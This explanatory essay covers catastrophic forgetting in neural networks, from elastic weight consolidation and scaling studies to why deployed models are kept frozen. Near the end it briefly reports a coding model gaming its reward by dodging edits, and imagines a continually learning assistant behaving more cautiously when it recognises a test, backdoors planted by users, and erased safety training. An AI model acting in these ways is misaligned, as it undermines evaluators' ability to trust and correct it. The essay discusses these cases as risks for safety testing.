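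"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" (2017) argued that a generally intelligent agent must learn and remember many tasks. In the real world, these tasks may come without labels, switch unpredictably, and not recur for a long time. Neural networks lose earlier tasks under these conditions, and the paper described replay as impractical when there are many tasks. It concluded that progress depends on algorithms that keep old skills without the old data.

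The weakest part of this argument is the step about storage. It is possible to keep a record that grows in proportion to the number of tasks, though it may be too expensive, depending on the price of storage and computing and on how much practice each old skill needs. The argument also concerns the ability to learn tasks in sequence, which a developer could achieve before release, so it does not establish that a generally intelligent system must keep changing its weights while people use it.

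The team did not think the barrier was permanent either. In the same paper, they described a widespread belief that forgetting is "an inevitable feature of connectionist models" and set out to refute it with two sets of experiments.

In one test, every task was to recognise the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new but fixed order, so all the tasks were equally hard. The network trained on each task for a fixed time and never saw that task's data again. With ordinary training, performance on the first task collapsed once training on the second began, and worsened as more tasks followed. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced this forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles,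 but with EWC errors grew only modestly over a large number of tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with shuffled and rotated digits, and also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it slightly impaired new learning.

The harder test used Atari video games. For each run, Kirkpatrick and colleagues picked ten games at random from 19, each of which a single network could learn to play at human level. The agent practised one game at a time for long stretches, returning to games several times in random order. Its score on each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks, one per game.

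Besides using the penalty, the Atari agent kept a short-term store of recent play for each game it recognised and trained on this store by replay. Each game also had a small number of weights of its own, and the network had about four times as many weights as the standard one. The Atari result is therefore evidence for combining replay over short periods with protected weights over long ones.

The researchers also tested the penalty's importance measure by adding noise to a trained agent's weights in directions that, according to the measure, should have no effect on its play. The agent's score fell as much as when they spread the noise over all the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and that this was probably its main limitation.

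DeepMind was more measured elsewhere. Its post for a general audience, *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, says forgetting is "considered one of the fundamental limitations of neural networks", but concludes that it is "not an insurmountable challenge". In the abstract of the journal version of their paper, published in March 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the inability to learn tasks in sequence "one weakness" of deep networks and offer "a practical solution".

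Other prominent statements from the period mostly asked for new methods. In a 2017 review of what AI could learn from neuroscience, Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran of the EWC team, with two colleagues, described forgetting as a significant challenge for the development of AI. In a 2019 review of continual learning, German Parisi and colleagues called it a long-standing challenge and a major drawback of deep networks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2017 to fund systems that would keep learning while in use without losing earlier skills.

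In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, listed ten concerns and argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. Forgetting is not one of the ten. The closest is his concern that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, which is about a changing environment rather than the loss of old skills.

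### Did the proposed remedies work?

Kemker and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "catastrophic forgetting is not solved" despite "popular claims", for which they cited the EWC paper. They suspected that the digit experiments were too easy, so they also tested on photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images each, and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. They compared each remedy with a network trained on everything at once, which identified 62.1% of the birds and 46.1% of the sounds correctly.

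The networks faced three tests. In the first, the input data were shuffled in a new way for each session, as in the digit experiments. In the second, the network learned half of the categories together and then the rest one at a time. In the third, it learned birds and then sounds, or the reverse.

Besides EWC, they tried four systems. PathNet freezes a route through the network for each task. GeppNet stores all its training data and replays it, and a variant adds a short-term memory for examples it classifies with low confidence. Only some units in the Fixed Expansion Layer respond to each input. The scores in the table are averages over the data sets, and a score of 1 means the system did as well as a network trained on all the data at once.

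| Method | Shuffled inputs | One new category at a time | Birds and sounds in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.594 | 0.085 | 0.600 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.586 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| PathNet | 0.706 | not tested | 0.666 |
| GeppNet | 0.284 | 0.818 | 0.275 |
| GeppNet with short-term memory | 0.229 | 0.790 | 0.222 |
| Fixed Expansion Layer | 0.234 | 0.347 | 0.453 |

EWC did almost as well as joint training when the network learned birds and sounds in turn. In the other tests, its average was about the same as an unprotected network's. Only the two versions of GeppNet handled new categories well, but they needed much more time and memory. On the birds, GeppNet took 1,123 minutes to train and used about 53 megabytes, compared with 15 minutes and 4 megabytes for the unprotected network. PathNet could not be tested on new categories because it must know which session a question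 comes from.

Kemker and colleagues tested some of the methods under harder conditions than their inventors had. EWC's inventors had stored held-back examples from old tasks and used them to limit forgetting, which Kemker and colleagues did not allow. This may help explain why EWC had such a small advantage on shuffled digits, scoring 0.746 against 0.702 with no protection. They also gave GeppNet only two to five units per category on the birds and sounds, whereas its inventors had used 90 per category on digits. The comparison shows that none of the methods worked in all the tests at this size, but it is weaker evidence about how well each could do with careful tuning.

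### Storing the data and training again

Researchers on all sides accepted that a developer can avoid forgetting by training on old and new data together. French reported that every scheme for mixing old items into new training had reduced it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that when training interleaves the data from several tasks, "forgetting does not occur". Kemker and colleagues, who were the most sceptical about the remedies, conceded that outside embedded and personalised systems, forgetting is "often overcome simply by storing new training examples and then re-training". Sometimes developers need to retrain only the last few layers.

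They objected to the time this takes. They also wanted systems that keep learning for as long as they are in use, and wrote that fixing forgetting "is critical to making agents that incrementally improve after deployment". A device with little memory, for example, cannot store all its past data. So they recommended that researchers limit the total memory a method may use, and doubted that methods that keep all their old data would be very practical.

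How serious forgetting was therefore depended on what a network was for. For a psychologist in 1990, retraining on all the data did not solve the problem, because people learn one thing after another without going back over their whole past. French called the usual procedure, in which a network sees all its material together and repeatedly, "a very contrived kind of learning". Retraining might be impossible on a small device. A company that kept its data and could afford another training run could deliver a model with both the old and the new skills.

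### What they expected from larger networks

None of these experimenters predicted that larger networks would forget just as badly, and several expected size to help. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that older networks forgot easily because their designers had kept them barely large enough for the first task. On digits, their best network with dropout had 56% more weights than their best without it, and they thought the extra capacity might explain much of its resistance to forgetting. Dropout also gave better results when the tasks were unrelated, but there the best networks with dropout were usually smaller than the best without it.

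Kirkpatrick and colleagues also relied on spare capacity to make EWC work. Kemker and colleagues kept the networks at a similar size to make the comparison fair. When they relaxed this rule, the Fixed Expansion Layer sometimes improved significantly but needed forty times as much memory, which they counted against it. The unprotected networks in their main comparison took up 2 to 4 megabytes.

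## Do larger models forget less?

Larger models often forget less, but size alone doesn't explain it. A large model pretrained on broad data usually keeps most of its abilities through brief training on new material, but even these models can forget when that training goes on longer. A large network trained from scratch may forget as much as a small one. Early experimenters had hoped that spare capacity would reduce forgetting, and from 2021 researchers tested this directly on much larger networks.

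### Evidence that size and pretraining help

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, studied eight image classifiers. Five were ResNets, a standard design for images, with 14 to 62.6 million weights. The other three were vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, with 5.7 to 86.7 million weights. All eight first trained on about 14 million photographs in some 26,000 categories. They then learned to classify small photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

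A model can forget little only because it learns little, so the researchers trained each one on the second task with several step sizes and recorded its accuracy on both tasks during training. They could then compare the best second-task accuracy each model reached for a given accuracy on the first. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and the largest lost less than half a percent. In earlier experiments on the same kind of sequence of tasks, a smaller network without pretraining had lost close to 40% with no protection against forgetting, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay.

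The largest transformer also learned ten tasks in a row, each with ten categories, and lost an average of 1.8% accuracy per task. Size helped, by varying amounts, with clip art, house numbers, and photographs of pets, flowers, birds and cars. For transformers, the average error on the two tasks fell as a power of the number of weights, with exponents from −0.99 for flowers to −0.31 for house numbers. Doubling the model's size would therefore roughly halve the error for flowers but cut it by only about a fifth for house numbers.

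Ramasesh and colleagues then trained ResNets from scratch on the two small tasks. They stopped the pretrained ResNets early on the first task so that both kinds began the second task with the same accuracy. The pretrained networks forgot less, and larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones. Size made little difference to forgetting in the networks trained from scratch.

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, found something similar in text. They started with 3-billion-weight and 11-billion-weight versions of T0, a language model already trained on 50 datasets of instructions and answers. They taught it eight new tasks one after another, such as writing haiku, simplifying text and answering questions about COVID-19 from memory. During each task they mixed in 1% of the data from the earlier ones (1,000 examples out of 100,000).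 At the end, the larger model had kept 99.8% of the scores it could reach by training on one task at a time, and the smaller model 98.0%. On 12 datasets that neither model had trained on, the larger model's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.4%.

Without the old examples, the 3-billion-weight model forgot these 12 datasets catastrophically while learning a single new task. Mixing in 0.25% of the old data prevented almost all of the loss.

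Scialom and colleagues credited pretraining rather than size. They repeated the sequence with T5-small, a much smaller pretrained model, which did worse on the tasks but kept most of what it learned. They also tried a 3-billion-parameter model that started from random weights, and it failed to learn the tasks properly. This failure shows that pretraining helped with learning, but it is weak evidence about forgetting, because that model had little to forget. The T5-small result is better evidence that size matters less than pretraining.

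Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, studied models that continue pretraining on a stream of new data and are fine-tuned for particular tasks only later. These models resisted forgetting, and they retained more when the pretraining was self-supervised, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that pretraining helped both with and without labels, but they did all of it before the sequence of tasks.

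### Why pretrained models interfere less with themselves

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the networks represent images. The last layer before the output turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. They measured how much the representations of two groups of images, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

$$S_{AB}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}\big(f(a)\cdot f(b)\big)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,a'}\big(f(a)\cdot f(a')\big)^2\;\sum_{b,b'}\big(f(b)\cdot f(b')\big)^2}}.$$

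The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The numerator compares every image in $A$ with every image in $B$, and the denominator adjusts for how similar the images within each group are. The result is 0 if the two groups have nothing in common and 1 if their representations are identical.

For a ResNet with 42.5 million weights, the average overlap between categories from different tasks was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 when pretrained. The overlap shrank as pretrained models grew larger, but showed no clear trend with size in networks trained from scratch. Transformers had less overlap than ResNets and also tended to forget less.

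This fits the rule that damage is proportional to overlap times error. In the earlier experiments with small classifiers, training on animals and objects together separated their representations, and pretraining on 26,000 categories presumably does the same at a much larger scale. However, the researchers only measured overlap and forgetting together and did not change one to test its effect on the other. They call the reduced overlap a partial explanation. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises another possible explanation from Mehta and colleagues, who found that pretrained weights lie in flatter regions, where a given change in the weights raises the error on old tasks less.

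Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights. They trained each model on film reviews and then for much longer on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on the two kinds of text improved with model size, but without the regular pattern they had seen with image models.

### When larger language models forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite trend. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open language model, on five writing tasks in a row, without reusing examples from earlier tasks. After each task, they tested the models on general abilities that the five tasks did not teach. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from a model's original score, averaged over the five rounds of testing.

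| Weights | Knowledge score before (%) | Knowledge score after (%) | Forgetting: knowledge (%) | Forgetting: reasoning (%) | Forgetting: reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.19 | 23.84 | 9.54 | 6.73 | 18.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.72 | 24.52 | 10.72 | 6.48 | 24.29 |
| 3 billion | 30.04 | 24.29 | 14.63 | 11.09 | 27.56 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.08 | 25.61 | 18.37 | 13.62 | 26.75 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models forgot more because they had more knowledge to lose. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The largest model fell from about 8 points above that level to less than 1 point above it, while the smallest fell from about 2 points above to slightly below. Every model therefore lost nearly all the knowledge that this test could detect. These results don't show that larger models are more prone to forgetting, but greater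 size clearly didn't protect them. On the reasoning tests, the largest model scored higher after the five tasks (49.24%) than the smallest (41.97%).

All five writing tasks came from the eight that Scialom and colleagues had used. Replay is probably the main reason for the different outcome, since even a tiny share of old examples had been enough to stabilise T0. Luo and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind when they mixed 10,000 general instruction examples into the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama, another open model. Its accuracy on one group of knowledge questions fell from 34.72% to 30% with the added examples and to 26.8% without them.

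Other researchers have also found that fine-tuning erodes general ability. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) cites one study in which fine-tuned models did worse than their originals on several tasks, and another in which training models to act as agents lowered their general performance. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started out more capable, but with ordinary fine-tuning, models of every size faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. *CapTrack* (2026), which groups models into small, medium and large, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities.

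### Lazy and feature-learning networks

Researchers also disagreed about networks without pretraining. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that increasing a network's width, the number of units in each layer, reduced forgetting by a surprising amount. This seems to contradict the finding that larger ResNets trained from scratch forgot no less than smaller ones. In 2023, Wenger and colleagues found that the benefit of width disappeared with longer training.

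*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits all three results. In the *lazy* regime, a network learns a task by combining the features its units already detect in new ways, and the features themselves barely change from their starting point. In the *feature-learning* regime, also called the rich regime, training reshapes the features to suit the data. The simplified network with fixed features, used earlier to explain why half-similar tasks interfere most, is an extreme case of lazy learning.

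Making a network wider can push it towards lazy learning. In the usual set-up, the more units contribute to the output, the less each one has to change to produce the same total correction, so individual features barely change in an extremely wide network. But designers can scale the output and the step size so that features change by the same amount at any width.

Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths in both set-ups, showing them small photographs a few categories at a time. Wider networks forgot less in the usual set-up, but not when the features were free to change equally at every width.

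They then adjusted the amount of feature learning with a setting that runs from 0, fully lazy, to 1. At low values the networks forgot little but also learned each task less well. Above a threshold, forgetting rose sharply. Overall performance was best at about 0.1 for every width. Above that value, wider networks performed no better than narrow ones. But when the networks trained on all the data at once, more feature learning and more width always helped.

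They also derived a version of the overlap-times-error rule for networks whose features can change. The overlap between old and new examples stays the same throughout training in a lazy network, but it changes with the features in a feature-learning network. Two tasks that hardly interfere at first may therefore interfere more later.

With longer training and reasonably large steps, features drift further from their starting point, and a wide network leaves the lazy regime. Graldi and colleagues repeated the experiment of Wenger and colleagues and found that this drift increased, which supports their explanation of why the benefit of width had disappeared.

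The explanation also covers pretraining. In a further experiment, each task had many categories, so the first task taught features useful for later ones. After that task, the network's training became lazy, changing its features little. Greater width then reduced forgetting and improved final performance. A large pretrained model would similarly do most of its feature learning before the sequence begins and need only small changes afterwards. This plausibly explains why pretrained networks benefit from size, but the evidence comes from small image networks, and the calculations for infinitely wide networks used only 30 images of digits.

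### What the theory of linear models proves

Extra capacity provably reduces forgetting in one simple case, the overparameterised linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs with more weights, $p$, than training examples, $n$. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) proves that forgetting in such a model becomes arbitrarily small, with high probability, if $p/n$ is large enough. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, show that a sufficiently overparameterised model trained on two tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting, still has a low error on the first task.

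A simplified calculation shows why larger models can forget less. In a linear model with $p$ weights, training on $n$ examples can move the weights only along $n$ directions, one for each example's input. If the second task's inputs point in random directions, then on average a share $n/p$ of an old input's squared length lies along them. With 100 examples and 10,000 weights, the share is 1%, so the new training hardly changes the old answers.

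These proofs do not cover feature learning, because a linear model's features never change. They also assume that the two tasks are essentially random rearrangements of each other, which leaves out moderately similar tasks, the ones that interfered most in several earlier experiments. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) gives a related analysis but assumes that only a few features matter for each task. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the theory of forgetting in neural networks as largely missing. It also reports a general argument by Guha and Lakshman that increasing width has diminishing returns.

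A large $p/n$ also doesn't last indefinitely. A linear model with $p$ weights can fit at most $p$ independent examples exactly, so a hundred unrelated tasks of 100 examples each would use up all 10,000 weights. After that, learning something unrelated would generally reduce accuracy on the old tasks.

### One more task or an endless stream

Language models probably face a similar limit. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 250 to 500 megabytes for a billion weights. They argue that once pretraining has nearly filled this capacity, a model can't store anything new without overwriting something.

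To test this, the researchers pretrained small models on text, then taught them Spanish while penalizing them for changing their earlier predictions on text the models had generated. One model, pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight, improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, with 6 million weights, was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and every gain in Spanish made its English worse. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining error, the larger ones forgot less. Practising old text reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

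This may matter for models meant to be cheap to run, which developers sometimes keep small and train on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. However, most of the experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights and taught them only one new task.

Ramasesh and colleagues had found that more pretraining always reduced forgetting. The results probably differ because the earlier study measured forgetting of a small task learned after pretraining, while Marek and colleagues measured forgetting of the pretraining material itself.

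*A Deafening Silence* (2026) tests how forgetting depends on both model size and the amount of new training, using Pythia, a family of open language models. It measures forgetting as the rise in a model's prediction error on old text. With 160 million weights, the error rose by as much as 3.1 nats, meaning that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell on average to less than a twentieth of its former value. With 12 billion weights, the error rose by only 0.10 nats, and the probability fell by about 10%. But the larger model also received far fewer new tokens per weight. Large models forgot too when they were trained for longer, and the paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent". In a version with 410 million weights, the error rose by 1.27 nats after training on 400 million tokens of computer code, ten times the usual amount.

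Resistance to forgetting on the next task is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would forget over an unlimited stream of tasks. A huge model fine-tuned briefly on a company's documents may lose almost nothing, but the same model trained every day for years would receive much more training relative to its size. Developers could respond by replaying old data or adding capacity, and both would cost money.

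*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. But larger models take so much more computing to pretrain that the progress they lost had still taken substantially more computing to achieve. Mixing just 1% of the pretraining data into fine-tuning helped limit the forgetting.

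Size also affects how well a model learns new material. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks on one kind of data and then on another. Narrow networks learned the second kind less well than if they had started with it, because they reused many of the same units. Sufficiently wide networks used more separate units and were almost unaffected. The problem persisted in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Those that spent the first half of training on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models trained on English throughout. The larger language models were trained on more data, so they had little more spare capacity for each new example than the smaller ones.

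### Facts, skills and trained behaviour

A model can keep one ability and lose another. Ramasesh and colleagues tested their image classifiers on the original 26,000 categories after fine-tuning, and most scores fell sharply. After training on house numbers, the largest transformer's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 30.2%, and the largest ResNet's fell from 44.6% to 0.3%, even though the ResNet had forgotten almost nothing on the sequence of two small photograph tasks. Some of this loss may be recoverable, since the old output layer may no longer match features that have shifted, but the test does not measure how much.

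In the experiments of Scialom and colleagues, models could also forget facts they had memorised, such as the answers in the COVID-19 task. T5-small's score on that task, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, fell from 54.1 to 49.5 by the end of the sequence, its largest relative loss on any of the eight tasks. The 11-billion-weight model's score fell from 90.0 to 89.8. The larger model was also built from a better starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found little difference in how fast four sizes of ResNet forgot moderately hard examples, though the largest forgot hard ones more slowly.

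*CapTrack* separates what a model can do, what it does by default and how well it follows a required format. Fine-tuning can change one of these more than the others. For example, a model might still know how to cite a source but stop doing it unless a user asks. Small models lost more of their citation behaviour than larger ones, one of the few clear effects of size in the study. *CapTrack* concludes that forgetting depends mainly on the training goal, the data and the ability in question. A company worried about a model losing its safety training would therefore need to test the model's safety behaviour directly, since a high general knowledge score might not reveal the loss.

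The models in the size experiments were also much smaller than the largest models. The biggest image classifier in the study by Ramasesh and colleagues had 86.7 million weights, and the largest language model in the Pythia tests had 12 billion. BLOOMZ has a version with 176 billion weights, but Luo and colleagues lacked the computing power to train anything above 7.1 billion. They thought a model with 70 billion or more might need smaller changes to learn a new task, and so might forget less. Developers of today's leading models seldom publish their size, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger those models are than the ones tested. The task sequences were also short, with ten tasks in the longest image experiment, eight for T0 and five for BLOOMZ.

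## Why are deployed models kept frozen?

A large pretrained model can usually take in a modest amount of new training without much damage, so forgetting doesn't fully explain why deployed models stay the same. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes forgetting as less of an issue now. Developers also freeze models because sharing one set of weights among many users is cheap, feedback from those users is patchy and often private, and safety test results are of little use if the model changes the next day.

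### How developers update frozen models

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may fine-tune the next version on feedback collected during deployment, but they evaluate that version before releasing it.

Developers release new versions quickly. In September 2025, Jain et al. (2025) wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers released a named model every few months. The pace had picked up by late 2026. Mowshowitz included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among the new releases in *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. Seven weeks later, *AI #195* (19 November) mentioned its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, along with recent models from Anthropic and Google.

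Each version can keep the previous one's knowledge because the developer still has the old data and can afford to train on it again, either from scratch or by replay. The series of models therefore learns continually, adding new abilities while keeping old ones, even though each model stops learning once it is released.

This is a slow and unreliable way for a model to learn from a particular user. The Oxford post gives the example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake in a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. The next version will avoid the mistake only if the developer collects those corrections and they carry enough weight among the data from everyone else.

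### Serving many users with one set of weights

To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply by them, and reading is the slow part. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, estimated in April 2026 on Patel's podcast (episode *Reiner Pope*) that most of the graphics processors (GPUs) running these models can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight. A GPU generating text for one person uses each weight once per token, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for more weights. Operators avoid this by collecting requests from many users into a batch. The chip then reads the weights once and uses them for every sequence (piece of text in progress) in the batch.

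The chip stays busy when the batch size $B$ is at least

$$B \approx \frac{\text{multiplications per second}}{\text{weights read per second}}\times\frac{\text{total weights}}{\text{weights used per token}}.$$

The first ratio is about 300. The second is greater than 1 for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Pope takes it to be 8 for DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, which gives a batch of $300\times 8=2{,}400$ sequences. He says operators usually double or triple this. The estimate is rough, because he also says DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 700 billion weights per token. That is a ratio of 19, which would make the batch about 5,700 sequences.

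A batch of 2,000 sequences that advances about 64 times a second produces 128,000 tokens a second. A popular AI service can easily fill such a batch, but a single person can't. Patel's August 2026 essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, concludes that computing might be 100 or more times less efficient for a person with private weights. Pope's figures support this. With one sequence, the chip reads only the weights that sequence needs, but it does one multiplication with each when it could do 300, so each token costs about 300 times as much as in a full batch. A company whose staff and agents keep thousands of sequences running at once could serve its own weights efficiently, so Patel expects personalised weights to favour large organisations.

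His estimate depends on a condition, which he states: the new knowledge must require changes to the full set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition. For user $k$, a table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W_k = W + X_kY_k^{\mathsf T},$$

where $X_k$ and $Y_k$ are tall, narrow tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $X_k$ and $Y_k$ have 16 columns each, they hold about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many.

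*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that multiplies the whole batch by the shared $W$ and then adds each user's correction separately. Merging each adapter into the base model instead would require a full copy of the model for every adapter and lose the benefit of batching. By a rough calculation like Pope's, reading a private adapter 0.8% the size of the model takes about $300\times0.008\approx2.4$ times as long as the computation for one token. With the shared weights' portion of the reading added, a token takes a little over three times as long as on a fully shared model, instead of 300 times. This ignores the time spent reading the conversation so far, which both kinds of service must do.

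Working systems show that the idea is practical for small models. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to thousands of users from a single GPU. Its software loaded each adapter from storage when a request for it arrived, and could move adapters out to ordinary memory or disk. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) suggests that a service could run thousands or even hundreds of thousands of adapters on one base model. Serving many adapters still adds some overhead, because the chip can't combine different users' adapters into one batched multiplication. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a variant called FastLoRA avoids this problem by doing extra arithmetic, which is worthwhile when many users with different adapters are active at once.

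Serving cost is therefore a serious obstacle to private weights only if an adapter is too small to hold what a model learns in a workplace, which may well be the case. Transformer says adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill, and Chan points out that they are a single step rather than a way to accumulate knowledge. Serving twenty-five adapters on a small model is also a much smaller task than serving one for every customer of a leading AI company.

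### Feedback from users

A model that learns from use needs feedback on its outputs. Cursor has one of the best sources of feedback in Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it. In September 2025 Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a huge amount of clear feedback.

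Jain and colleagues explain how they turned these verdicts into training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and on possible follow-up edits elsewhere in the code.

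Cursor's training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own suggestions, so after every update Cursor had to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before updating again. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. That makes the tool less distracting, but it is a narrow improvement in judging when to make a suggestion.

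Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, was harder to train this way. Jackson and colleagues say its feedback is noisy, so they need large batches of interactions to see progress. They also found that Composer had started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing would have collapsed, but the team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

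Most work gives much less feedback than programming. A programmer reacts to one of Composer's edits within an hour, but a client may take months to discover a flaw in a contract and may never report it to the software that drafted it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but also clearer, because users will judge finished results. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still rely on people to supply neatly packaged data. An employee can work out from a colleague's silence that something went wrong, but no one has shown a reliable way to train models on such signals.

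### Privacy, sabotage and reliability

Learning from people's work requires access to it. The Blaze's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* (2026) describes Muse, Meta's personal agent, which ran on Meta's servers without encryption, so Meta could look at conversations for safety checks and AI training. Meta planned to offer an encrypted version later in the year. Businesses have more to protect. The Mint column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. The firm might accept this in its own private copy of the model, but would be unlikely to accept it in a model its competitors also use.

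Removing information that training has put into a model's weights is also difficult, and according to the Oxford post, nobody knows how to do it reliably. If a system instead keeps a client's details in a document that the model reads, someone can delete the document.

Patel still expects AI companies to press for this data. He thinks they may subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, and may deny their best models to customers who refuse. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's without losing anything. A model that had learned a customer's business over many months would be much harder to replace, so the AI company could also charge more for it.

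Users can also do damage deliberately. Transformer warns that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist. Patel worries about the plan to pool what a model learns from many users, because one of them could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. With frozen weights, a user who misleads a model in conversation doesn't change the weights other people use.

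Frozen weights also make a model more predictable. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's news site. He thinks a continually learning model might behave differently for different users, which raises problems of consistency and security. Even planned releases can disappoint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly went on using Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can stay with an older model only if it remains available and unchanged. Under daily updates, a provider would have to keep old copies, or test every update as Cursor does and hold back those that make the model worse.

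### What daily changes would do to safety testing

The Mint column says that safety concerns are probably all that stops AI companies from releasing continually learning models. That seems too strong, given the problems with serving and feedback, but the safety concerns would remain even if engineers solved those problems.

Safety testing now works on a fixed model. Evaluators probe it for dangerous abilities and write a report, and the developer decides whether to release that same model. The results can affect whether a model is released. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had to withdraw what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it didn't reliably behave as intended.

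If the weights change every day, the report no longer describes the deployed model. The Oxford post describes how a coding assistant that learns from its users might change. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason. If the updates reward user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

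These scenarios are hypothetical, but ordinary fine-tuning already has similar effects. Later training can overwrite safety behaviour like any other skill. Chan cites research in which training on harmless, widely used data sets weakened a language model's safety behaviour. She also mentions that someone trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a small collection of web text, and the result resembled a model that had only been pre-trained.

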